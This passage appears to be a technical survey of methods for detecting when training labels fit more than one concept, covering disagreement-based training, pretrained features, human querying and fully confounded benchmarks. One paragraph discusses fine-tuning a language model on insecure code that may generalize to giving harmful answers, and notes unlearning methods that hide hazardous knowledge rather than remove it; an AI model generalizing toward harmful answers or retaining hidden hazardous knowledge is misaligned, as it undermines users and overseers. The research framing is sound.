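Developers sometimes know roughly how often the concepts will conflict, for example from a count of the cows a farm keeps on sandy ground. When they don't, Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE several times with different lower bounds and comparing the validation loss. This is the source loss plus the disagreement loss, measured on pictures held back from training.

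The losses are comparable because ACE averages over the pictures it selects. A higher bound selects more pictures, but the average should stay low as long as enough real cross-type pictures are available. For the correct pair in the example, with each classifier 99% confident, the disagreement loss would be:

| Lower bound | Pictures selected | Of these, cross-type | Disagreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
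| 5% | 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 12% | 120 | 100 | 1.57 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 4.64 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 7.39 |

The loss jumps as soon as the bound passes the true mix rate, so the developer would choose 10%, the highest bound before the jump. In practice, the loss would rise more gradually, because ACE trains new heads for each bound, and these heads can reduce the loss by becoming less confident about ordinary pictures.

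Daniels and colleagues tried this on their four image data sets, varying both the total bound and the bound for the rarer kind of disagreement. The validation loss predicted the mix rate very well on the two artificial data sets and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their cutoff was the highest bound whose loss was within the lowest 20%, which worked reasonably well. But they acknowledge that they chose this cutoff ad hoc, using knowledge of the true mix rate and the test results. The experiment therefore shows that the loss is informative, but not that a developer without target labels could use it to pick the right bound. The search also takes many training runs.

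The same validation loss can also help choose other settings, such as when to stop training. For ACE, it correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. The source loss alone was misleading, since lower values tended to go with worse test results. Lee and colleagues, however, could tune DivDis by source accuracy on the original Waterbirds data, which contain counterexamples. The source loss was also a good guide for D-BAT, probably because too much disagreement makes its second model mislabel source pictures.

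Benoit and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use an estimate of the mix rate to combine several disagreement losses in suitable proportions, or to collect unlabeled data with a mix rate that suits the chosen loss. For example, discarding 800 of the 900 ordinary pictures would raise the mix rate from 10% to 50%, where DivDis works best. An OOD detector would not reliably separate ordinary pictures from disputed ones, because it flags unfamiliar pictures.

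### When the mix rate may be zero

A detector has to work even when the deployment data contain no conflicts, which is the hardest case for these losses. The mix rate is then zero, so any positive lower bound is too high. ACE still selects its quota of pictures from every batch and trains the heads to disagree on them, so disagreement on some pictures is not by itself evidence of ambiguity.

The search for a lower bound doesn't solve this. Without cross-type pictures, the correct pair would have a disagreement loss of about 9.2 at every bound in the table, so there would be no jump to find. A cutoff at the lowest 20% of losses would still return one of the bounds, because some runs always have lower losses than others.

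Repeating the search with held-back source pictures in place of the target data gives a baseline. The mix rate of those pictures is zero if the correlation is complete. If the real target data don't give a clearly lower loss than this baseline at small bounds, there is little evidence that the concepts conflict. A lower loss is still not proof, because the heads may have used an unrelated feature, such as the camera, to disagree.

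Very small mix rates also don't work with small batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target pictures for their image data sets. When ACE selects each kind of disagreement separately, it rounds down, so with batches of 64 it selects nothing if the bound is below about 3%. At a bound of 1%, it needs a batch of 200 to select one picture of each kind. Even if the true mix rate is 1% and the two kinds are equally common, more than a third of such batches would contain no cow on sand.

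## Using pretrained representations to propose candidate concepts

A disagreement loss controls how often two predictors differ, but the features they start from largely determine what they differ about. No head can recover the animal rule from features that encode only the ground. Broad pretraining data includes many things in many places, so a network pretrained on it may already have separate features for the animal and the ground, even if the two always appear together in the later training set.

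### Why disagreement alone is not enough

Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of predictors can fit the source data, disagree with one another on at least half of the target pictures, and still miss the intended concept. A target set of four pictures is enough to see how. Suppose it contains two cows on sand followed by two camels on grass. With 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", the animal rule labels them 1100. Seven other labelings are:

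| Labels | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0011 | go by the ground |
| 0000 | "cow" only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass |
| 1111 | "cow" if the animal is a cow or the ground is grass |
| 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110 | arbitrary |

Any two of these labelings agree on at most two pictures, and each matches the animal rule on at most two. A standard construction from coding theory extends the example to larger sets. For 1,024 pictures, it gives 2,047 predictors, none more accurate than a coin toss, and any two of them disagree on at least half the pictures.

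The proof shows only that such sets exist. In practice, networks learn some labelings much more easily than others, and Benoit and colleagues measured this with an *agreement score*. They trained two networks from different random starts on the same labeling, then counted how often the two agreed on unseen pictures. The score is low for arbitrary labels, because each network fills the gaps in its own way. On Waterbirds, the results were:

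| Labeling | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels on the target pictures | 0.55 | 50% |
| Bird (intended) | 0.84 | 100% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Even without pretraining, both methods found orderly rules that another network could learn, but those rules did not classify the birds correctly. Pretraining greatly changed which rules the methods found, with little effect on how orderly those rules were.

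ImageNet is unusually well suited to this task. Its 1,000 classes include dozens of kinds of bird as well as lakesides and seashores, so training on it encourages a network to learn both concepts. Pretraining on ImageNet is unlikely to help as much with chest X-rays, because ImageNet contains neither collapsed lungs nor chest drains.

### Independent directions in one network

The most direct way to use a pretrained network is to put disagreeing heads on top of it, as DivDis does. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) needs no disagreement loss. It keeps the pretrained network fixed and works with the network's features, a list of up to about a thousand numbers per picture.

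1. **Project.** Find the direction in feature space that best predicts the source labels. Then find the best one at right angles to it, and continue until there are $d$ directions.
2. **Probe.** Describe each target picture by its position along these $d$ directions, and fit a linear classifier to a few labeled target pictures.

The directions don't have to match concepts. In the earlier logistic regression, the features of a picture were 3 or −3 for the ground and 1 or −1 for the animal. The direction that best predicts the source labels is (3, 1), which mixes the two, and the only one at right angles to it is (−1, 3). Without scaling the directions to length 1, the pictures have these positions:

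| Picture | Along (3, 1) | Along (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 10 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | −10 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | −8 | 6 |
| Camel on grass | 8 | −6 |

Testing each direction separately would give one rule that follows the ground and one that is useless on the source data. The animal rule combines the two directions. Adding three times the last column to the middle one gives 10, −10, 10 and −10. Real features contain many overlapping clues, so later directions can also predict the source labels, but each may still mix several clues.

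Using more directions makes it more likely that some combination matches the intended concept, but it also takes more labels to find that combination. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the extra target error in which the two main terms are, up to constants,

$$\|(I-\Pi_d)\,w^*\| + \sqrt{d/M}.$$

Here $w^*$ is the best linear classifier for the target data, $\Pi_d$ projects onto the $d$ directions, and $M$ is the number of labeled target pictures. The first term is the size of the part of $w^*$ that the directions leave out. With only the direction (3, 1), it is 0.95 for the animal rule (0, 1) and 0.32 for the ground rule (1, 0). With both directions, it is zero. The other term stays the same if $d$ and $M$ both quadruple.

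The experiments supported this. On Waterbirds, a single direction worked best when the target pictures kept the usual pairing of bird and background, but more directions helped when the pairing was reversed. With few target labels, the method improved accuracy by 5–15% over fitting a linear classifier to all the features. It also needed very little compute, with nearly 30,000 training runs taking less than a day on four ordinary processors once the features were stored.

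Project and Probe uses target labels to choose between concepts, whereas a detector has to flag that more than one concept fits. Chen and colleagues also tuned their settings on labeled target data, and they leave choosing directions without target labels to future work. A developer could look for unlabeled pictures with large values along directions where the source pictures hardly vary, such as (−1, 3) in the example. But this would mainly detect unfamiliar inputs, since a cartoon cow might have large values there too.

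### Several networks

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each predictor a different architecture and pretraining. They hope one network will place a picture of a cow on sand near other pictures of cows while another places it near other pictures of sand, so that simple classifiers built on the two networks disagree.

Networks pretrained in different ways organize pictures differently. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, and a network trained on class labels. For each picture, they found the 50 nearest neighbors among ImageNet training pictures according to each network and measured how much these sets overlapped. If CLIP shares 20 of its 50 neighbors with DINOv2 and 10 with the third network, its agreement score for that picture is the average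 of 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3.

They then trained a small predictor to estimate this score from one network's features. Over a larger set of networks, its estimates correlated with the measured scores at 0.70 to 0.77, accounting for roughly half of the variation. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which pictures to run through additional networks. But low agreement doesn't show that the candidate concepts conflict, because two networks can choose entirely different neighbors for a picture even when all of those neighbors show cows on grass.

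Changing the architecture or pretraining is also unlikely to be enough without a disagreement loss. Benoit and colleagues trained ten combinations of the two in the ordinary way on a fully confounded version of Waterbirds. The highest worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, and four were below 10%. A classifier that uses only the background scores 0%, so all ten seem to have relied mainly on the background.

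### Looking for parts and removing directions

Some methods look for concepts before training a classifier. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to divide pictures into regions and match each region to an entry in a learned dictionary. On Waterbirds, the network had no background labels, but its dictionary included one entry that matched backgrounds of trees or bamboo and another that matched water.

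A developer could find candidates by counting how often each dictionary entry occurs with each label. Entries for grass and for a cow's head would both be candidates if they occurred in every picture labeled "cow" and in none labeled "camel". Arefin and colleagues instead use the dictionary to sample rare combinations of entry and label more often, which requires the data to contain counterexamples. They warn that learned concepts may be harder for people to recognize than concepts that people define.

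Another way to get a second candidate is to remove a feature and see what a classifier learns without it. Let $h$ be the list of features for a picture and $v$ a direction of length 1. Then

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

is the same list without its component along $v$. Removing the ground direction, (1, 0), turns a cow on grass from (3, 1) into (0, 1), so training can only use the animal. This classifier and one trained on the full features would disagree on exactly the 100 cross-type pictures in the target set of 1,000.

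The choice of direction matters, because removing the mixed direction, (3, 1), would turn every training picture into (0, 0) and leave nothing to learn. The method also requires someone to suspect the ground already, or to go through a list of named directions and remove each in turn.

The same operation, called *concept ablation*, can be done inside a language model. For example, a developer might plan to fine-tune a model on insecure code, which fits both "give harmful answers in this area" and "give harmful answers". The developer could remove a direction for general malice during fine-tuning, then compare this model's answers to unrelated questions with those of a model fine-tuned without the removal. If their answers differ, the direction affected how the model generalized.

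A language model's neurons may already provide such directions. Each neuron in the relevant layers adds a fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is, to the vector that the model passes from layer to layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Adding these neurons' vectors changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. They also found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did after pretraining, which suggests that candidates could be listed before fine-tuning starts.

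Removing a concept completely may be difficult. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead. Similarly, removing a concept's direction from one layer could leave other traces of the concept for fine-tuning to use.

### Which pretrained network to use

Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT and DivDis with each of the ten combinations on two tasks. The first was the fully confounded Waterbirds set, scored by worst-group accuracy. The second was Office-Home, in which networks learn 65 kinds of everyday object from product pictures and clip art, then recognize them in photographs. The table shows six of the ten combinations. MAE, DINO and MoCo-v2 are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images, and a vision transformer is an image network with an architecture similar to a language model's.

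| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | **67.7%** | **70.5%** | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | **79.2%** | **70.7%** |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 47.6% | 11.2% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
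| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

The best network beat the runner-up by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the task and method, and no network was best on both tasks. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on these tasks poorly. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best here, and the DINO network had the third highest but did very badly with DivDis on both tasks.

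On Office-Home, much of this has little to do with finding several concepts. The vision transformer pretrained with ImageNet labels already reached 75.9% after ordinary training, and the MAE network 61.2%. D-BAT added only a few points to either. The DINO network reached 55.5% after ordinary training, so its 10.3% with DivDis looks more like the result of a training failure than of a missing feature.

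Waterbirds is the better test. After ordinary training, the vision transformer and the ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels were nearly equal, at 33.1% and 30.1%. With D-BAT, the ResNet-50 scored 10.5 points higher than the vision transformer. A developer could not have predicted this from the ordinary results, and would have needed labeled cross-type pictures to discover it. Some results were also unstable. For another of the ten networks, the standard deviation over three runs was 17 points.

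### The unlabeled data can reverse the ranking

The best network for a given training set also depends on the unlabeled pictures. Benoit and colleagues showed this using D-BAT and photographs from CIFAR-10. The intended rule separated five of the ten classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer) from the other five. They compared a fully connected network (MLP) with a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50.

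They began with two unintended rules, one especially easy for the MLP to learn and the other for the ResNet. The training set contained about 12,000 pictures, and both unintended rules agreed with the intended one on all of them. They then chose two sets of about 24,000 unlabeled pictures. In each set, the intended rule contradicted one of the unintended rules on every picture and was unrelated to the other. The test pictures came from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones.

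| In the unlabeled data, the intended rule always contradicts | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| the rule the MLP prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| the rule the ResNet prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns the rule that its architecture is biased toward. Each set of unlabeled pictures therefore has a mix rate of 1 for one architecture and 0.5 for the other. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 1, while at 0.5, disagreeing with the first model is no better than guessing. A mix rate describes a pair of concepts, so a developer who estimates it has to know which unintended concept the network will learn.

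Benoit and colleagues built these data sets to produce the reversal, so the results don't show how often it happens with ordinary data. When they replaced the MLP with a vision transformer, the ranking reversed again, but less sharply, from 76.4% against 58.1% to 68.1% against 79.0%. They tested only D-BAT. They expect DivDis to depend on the combination too, but its loss and joint training make a similar experiment hard to design.

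### Do human concepts match the divisions in learned features?

A network's features can yield the intended concept only if they contain something close to it. Daniels and colleagues' appeal to natural abstractions makes it plausible that they do. If the world divides into cows and camels, a network that learns to describe the world should find that division too. But a useful detector also requires that few other divisions be equally easy for the network to learn. Otherwise, the intended concept will be one of a long list of candidates.

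There is good evidence against the second part. Earlier work that Benoit and colleagues build on searched CIFAR-10 for labelings on which separately trained networks agree, and found many that networks learn reliably but that don't correspond to human categories. When such a labeling matched the human one throughout the training set and contradicted it throughout the test set, accuracy on the human categories fell from about 80% to 20%. But these labelings came from a deliberate search, which doesn't show that they often coincide with human concepts in real training data.

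Recent work on single neurons supports the first part. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that networks mostly don't mix unrelated concepts in each neuron. Researchers had long believed they did, which would make it hard to find a direction for "grass". The main example had been InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. When the network was given newer architectural features but kept the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

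In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute to unrelated subjects at different times. For example, one neuron promoted the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention "John", so someone searching such descriptions for candidate concepts would have missed it.

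The number of neurons to check is a practical problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

A network can also have interpretable neurons without separating the right concepts. A neuron that responds only to cows in pastures would be easy to describe, but it wouldn't help distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the ground. A list of concepts written by people may also leave out something the network uses.

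*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect such an omission. Its example is a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving toward one pole means moving away from the other. But going underground shortens both distances, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

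To find such contradictions in a network, they compare two human concepts $r$ and $l$ with a direction $j$ that a second model has extracted from the network's features without labels. If $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between the human concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are their similarities to the direction, there is a contradiction when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

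For the traveler, all three relationships are negative. The distances from the poles are negatively related to each other, although two concepts that are both negatively related to depth should be positively related.

The result depends on how one measures similarity. Ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish 50 simulations of a round Earth from 50 of a flat Earth, but it did when directions that affect the prediction near the decision boundary were given more weight. The weighted version could therefore reveal that a list of candidate concepts such as "animal" and "ground" is incomplete. However, adding the missing concept may not change any labels in deployment. To find out whether it does, a developer would have to train a predictor that uses the new concept and compare its labels with those of the other predictors.

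## From disagreement to a flag and a question for a person

A set of trained predictors gives several probabilities for each picture. A developer has to use them to decide which pictures a person should look at, and whether the batch as a whole suggests that the training labels fit more than one concept.

### Scoring a picture

Lee and colleagues rank target pictures by the total distance between the heads' predictions,

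$$\sum_{i<j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the probability of "cow" according to head $i$. With more than two labels, the distance between two heads can be half the sum of the absolute differences over all labels. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* uses this version and averages it over pairs, so the scores don't grow with the number of predictors. The mutual information from the entropy formula is an alternative, and it can rank pictures differently:

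| Probabilities of "cow" | Distance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The heads in the third row both choose "cow", yet their mutual information is higher than in the second row, where the labels differ. A stricter test avoids this by flagging a picture only if the heads give different labels and each is at least 90% confident. Only the first row meets both conditions. If the heads have learned the animal rule and the ground rule, the share of target pictures flagged estimates the mix rate, so it can serve as the signal for the whole batch.

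The entropy of the averaged prediction can't separate disagreement from shared uncertainty. In a test on ensembles of models that simulate users' responses, reported in *Wrong Together* (2026), disagreement between the models identified invalid estimates with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of their pooled responses.

### Setting the thresholds

Held-back source pictures show how high the scores get when the concepts don't conflict. If a developer scores 1,000 of them and sets the threshold so that 1% exceed it, well-trained heads would flag the 100 cross-type pictures and about nine others in the usual target set of 1,000. Without any shift, a batch of this size would have 15 or fewer flags about 95% of the time, so 109 is a clear alarm. At a mix rate of 1%, the total would be about 20, which is still an alarm, but half the flagged pictures would be ordinary ones.

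The threshold is an estimate that depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, more than half of unshifted batches would raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues instead calibrate the batch signal directly, as Detectron does. They take a high quantile of its values on many source samples, each the size of a deployment batch. Their method also draws each label at random from the predicted probabilities, so two predictors that both give a probability of 50% for an animal in thick fog will often disagree by chance. Calibration corrects for this only if fog is as common in deployment as in the source samples.

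If the heads trained to disagree on the target pictures, they may have memorized some of those disagreements, so comparing their disagreement rate there with the rate on source pictures is unfair. A developer with 1,000 target pictures can train on 500 and score the other 500, which would include about 50 cross-type pictures. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that sufficiently greater disagreement on unseen target data than on unseen source data implies a shift. But splitting a batch of 50 would leave too few to test, so Detectron runs the same training on source samples.

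Detectron also has a version that compares the entropies of the averaged predictions. On the heart disease data with ten patients, this version detected the shift in 45% of trials, compared with 24% for the disagreement rate. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend entropy for detecting shifts but find disagreement easier to interpret. For concept ambiguity, interpretability matters more, because someone has to look at the flagged pictures and recognize a pattern.

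### D-BAT on unfamiliar pictures

Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT makes an ensemble less confident about inputs unlike its training data. In the first experiment, pairs of small networks learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with cropped digits from 2 to 9 as the data to disagree on. The test pictures were blends of the form

$$t\cdot\text{one}+(1-t)\cdot\text{zero},$$

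with $t$ between −1 and 2. The ordinary digits are at 0 and 1, and at −1 the picture is a zero of double brightness with a one subtracted from it. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the decision boundary, between the two digits. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain far outside that range, and both kinds of ensemble were about 99% accurate on real digits. However, D-BAT's uncertainty varied widely over 20 runs. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that it is a by-product of diversity, which a pair of networks can achieve in many ways. A developer who trains one pair may therefore get a much worse detector than the average suggests.

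The second experiment used ensembles of four networks trained on five classes of CIFAR-10. D-BAT also trained its networks to disagree on pictures from the other five classes. The test pictures came from CIFAR-100, a data set with different classes. Ordinary ensembles often labelled these pictures with over 90% confidence. So did MC-Dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 70%, and its accuracy on the known classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

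Both experiments test novelty detection. Most CIFAR-100 pictures belong to none of the five training classes, so choosing between concepts would not give them a correct label. A developer who uses D-BAT to find cross-type pictures should expect some of the flagged pictures to be merely unfamiliar.

### What an answer settles

If a novelty detector flags a cartoon cow and a person labels it "cow", the label doesn't change the odds between the animal rule and the ground rule, because both predicted it. The same label on a cow on sand contradicts the ground rule, so it determines the labels of all 100 cross-type pictures in the usual target set and any that arrive later.

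The wording of the question can also bias the answer. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by terrain would still answer "cow" to "Which animal is this?", because the question assumes the animal rule. It is safer to show the developers several disputed pictures, grouped by how each head labels them, and ask which grouping they meant. They also need the option "neither", in case a flagged picture shows something unfamiliar, such as an airplane.

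Choosing questions this way is an old idea in *active learning*, the study of which labels a learner should request. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit every label so far, and each new label removes the hypotheses that predicted a different one. *Query by committee* takes several hypotheses from this set and requests a label for the input on which they disagree most. *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, requests the label that has the highest mutual information with the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues note that the DivDis loss resembles a common active learning criterion. However, DivDis trains the predictors to disagree, whereas active learning usually searches for inputs on which they already do.

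### How many labels it takes

After training, DivDis requests labels for the target pictures with the highest scores and keeps the head that gets the most right. On fully confounded versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, this *active querying* gave better worst-group accuracy with four labels than two other methods did with 128. One added the labeled target pictures to ordinary training, and the other retrained only the last layer. DivDis used its labels for an easier task, choosing between two classifiers it had already trained with the help of unlabeled target pictures.

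Using labels to choose between models helps little if all the candidates are poor. When Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to choose between two members of an ordinary ensemble on the confounded Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for the ensemble without selection and 82.4% for DivDis.

On pictures that pair a digit with a car or truck, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while about 32 were needed when the pictures were chosen at random. Developers can collect random labels before training, but many of those labels don't help choose between the heads because both heads classify the pictures the same way. At a mix rate of 10%, developers need 29 random pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one cross-type picture.

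Lee and colleagues also prove that, to choose the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m=\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads, a difference of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 877. The bound is so high because it ignores the fact that the heads agree on 90% of the pictures. If the developer samples only from the disputed pictures, and one head is always right about them, the difference is 1 and the bound falls to nine.

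Labeling only the disputed pictures is enough to compare the two heads' accuracy, because the heads are either both right or both wrong on all the others. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) points out that this doesn't hold for the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. F1 also depends on how many of the agreed labels are right, so a developer who uses it may have to label some undisputed pictures.

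Sometimes a person can choose between the heads without any target labels. Lee and colleagues made a heat map for each of the two heads on a training picture, and one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label refers to vehicles can pick the second head. This is easiest when the features occupy separate halves of the picture. It would be riskier with blurred backgrounds, for which Adebayo and colleagues found heat maps unreliable.

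### Wrong answers

One label is enough only if it is correct. If each answer is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others, a majority of $n$ answers (with $n$ odd) picks the wrong one of two concepts with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

With three answers and $q = 0.1$, this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%:

| Answers | Chance of picking the wrong concept |
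|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |

Collecting five labels takes little effort compared with training, so there is little reason to stop at one. But the calculation accounts only for slips of attention, not misunderstandings. If there is a 5% chance that the annotator thinks the task is about terrain, asking that annotator about more pictures can't reduce the risk of error much below 5%. A second annotator with the same unclear instructions may make the same mistake, so it is better to ask the developers.

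### When people are unsure

People can also disagree about a picture without anyone being careless. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two ways of handling such disagreement. Dawid and Skene (1979) treat it as a nuisance and estimate the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. Later work treats it as information about the input. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) takes the second view and argues against majority votes because they hide how much people's judgments varied.

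The classic method is risky here because, if seven annotators sort by the animal and three by the ground, it would probably rate the three as unreliable, although they may have understood the task as the developers did. Comparing each person's answers across several pictures can show whether people understand "cow" differently or the pictures are just foggy. People who understand the word differently will each answer consistently, while with foggy pictures the same person will go by the animal in one and seem to go by the ground in the next. If fog is the problem, the developers can ask about a clearer cross-type picture. If people interpret the word differently, more pictures won't help, and the developers have to decide what the label should mean.

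A few answers are not enough to tell whether people are divided. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to separate genuine ambiguity from the effect of a small sample. For example, if three of five people say "cow", the 95% interval for the share of the wider population who would say the same is 22% to 88%, assuming all shares were equally likely beforehand. With 30 out of 50, the interval is 46% to 72%.

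### When neither candidate is right

A correct answer can mislead the developers if the intended concept isn't among the candidates. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass, all taken with one camera, and camels on sand, all taken with another. One head has learned to classify by the ground and the other by the camera, but the developers wanted a head that classifies by the animal. When the first camera takes a picture of a cow on sand, the ground head gives "camel" and the camera head gives "cow". The person correctly answers "cow", and the developers keep the camera head.

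Several labels can reveal when neither head has learned the intended concept, but a single label cannot. With two possible labels, exactly one head is right about each disputed picture. If one head has learned the intended concept and 10% of the labels are wrong, that head should match about 14 of 16 labels. The chance of a split as close as 9 to 7 would be only about 0.05%, so a nearly even split suggests that neither head is right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most of their experiments, which is enough for this check.

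The pictures should also include both kinds of disagreement, since even sixteen pictures of cows on sand couldn't distinguish the animal rule from "a cow or grass". Labels for a few undisputed pictures are also useful, since an answer that contradicts both heads is evidence against both.

### While the question is open

Until someone answers, the classifier can label the pictures on which all candidates agree and leave the rest for a person. In the usual example, it would label 900 pictures and leave 100. If the intended concept is among the candidates, all 900 labels are correct. Similarly, a system that takes actions can avoid any action that scores very low under even one of its candidate reward functions.

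Ginsberg and colleagues build on *PQ learning*, a formal version of this idea that aims to keep the sum of two rates low: how often the classifier declines source inputs, and how often it answers wrongly on target inputs. In their CIFAR-10.1 experiment, accuracy on the pictures that no critic contradicted rose as they added critics, up to ten. The early critics tended to contradict the classifier on pictures it had mislabeled.

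Other fields provide some evidence that disagreement is a good reason to abstain. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) tested GEARS, a model that predicts the effects of altering genes, on 75 cases. Dropping the 20% of cases where GEARS differed most from a simple additive model reduced its average error by 19%. Choosing which cases to drop by the variance within an ensemble reduced the error by only 4%, and choosing them by Mahalanobis distance, a measure of novelty, could increase it. Comparing GEARS with a deliberately different predictor was therefore more informative than comparing several similar ones. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025), a model that helped choose laboratory experiments abstained on 20% of them. Abstaining because of disagreement instead of low confidence raised the share of successful experiments by 10.7%.

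Predictors can agree and still be wrong. In *Wrong Together*, 63.7% of the estimated differences were invalid, and keeping the 80% on which the predictors disagreed least lowered this only to 54.8%.

Declining to answer also has a downside, and how serious it is depends on how quickly a person can take over. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* describes a hospital that runs its detector on each week's X-rays and has doctors review the flagged ones over the following week. Heads that need a batch of target data would fit that schedule. In the chest drain example, however, the disputed X-rays include those of patients with an untreated collapsed lung, so a radiologist would have to read them right away.

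## Testing detectors on fully confounded training sets

Nobody can fully check a detector of concept ambiguity on ordinary deployment data, because nobody has a list of the concepts that fit the labels. Researchers therefore build data sets in which they know at least two of them:

1. **Choose two concepts** that people can label separately, such as the animal and the ground.
2. **Keep only training examples on which the concepts agree**, such as cows on grass and camels on sand.
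3. **Put cross-type examples in the unlabeled set and the test set.** The method sees the unlabeled pictures without any labels, and the researchers use the test labels for both concepts as an answer key.

### The main data sets

| Data set | Training examples | Planted concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrants | points in the upper left and lower right of a square | left or right; above or below |
| MNIST-CIFAR | a zero joined to a car, a one joined to a truck | vehicle; digit |
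| MNIST-Fashion | a zero or a one, each joined to its own kind of clothing | clothing; digit |
| Waterbirds-CC | landbirds on land, waterbirds on water | bird; background |
| CelebA-CC | for example, blond women and dark-haired men | hair color; gender |
| MultiNLI-CC | contradictory sentence pairs with a negation word, other pairs without one | contradiction; negation word |
| HappyFaces | smiling faces with the word HAPPY, other faces with SAD | expression; word |

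"CC" stands for complete correlation. In each of the first six sets, the concept listed first is the intended one, but HappyFaces has no intended concept.

The quadrant task takes the least compute, and its results are easy to see because one can draw each predictor's boundary. In a harder version, Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal positions, so the intended rule fit the training labels slightly worse than the other rule. DivDis still found both boundaries.

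Researchers can join any digit image to any vehicle image, so they can set the mix rate exactly and test what happens when the unlabeled pictures are of the wrong kind. Pagliardini and colleagues first gave D-BAT unlabeled pictures of digits with cars and trucks, and its better model classified 73.3% of the test vehicles correctly. When the unlabeled pictures paired digits with other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy fell to 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. In a version of the task with clothing in place of vehicles, the same change lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 89.0%.

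Waterbirds-CC is Waterbirds without the 240 training pictures that break the pattern, which leaves 4,555. Lee and colleagues used the original validation set as unlabeled data. According to Daniels and colleagues, about 40% of the target pictures show landbirds on water and 10% show waterbirds on land, for a mix rate of 50%. The DivDis loss is proper at exactly this mix rate for these proportions, so the standard version of this test suits DivDis unusually well.

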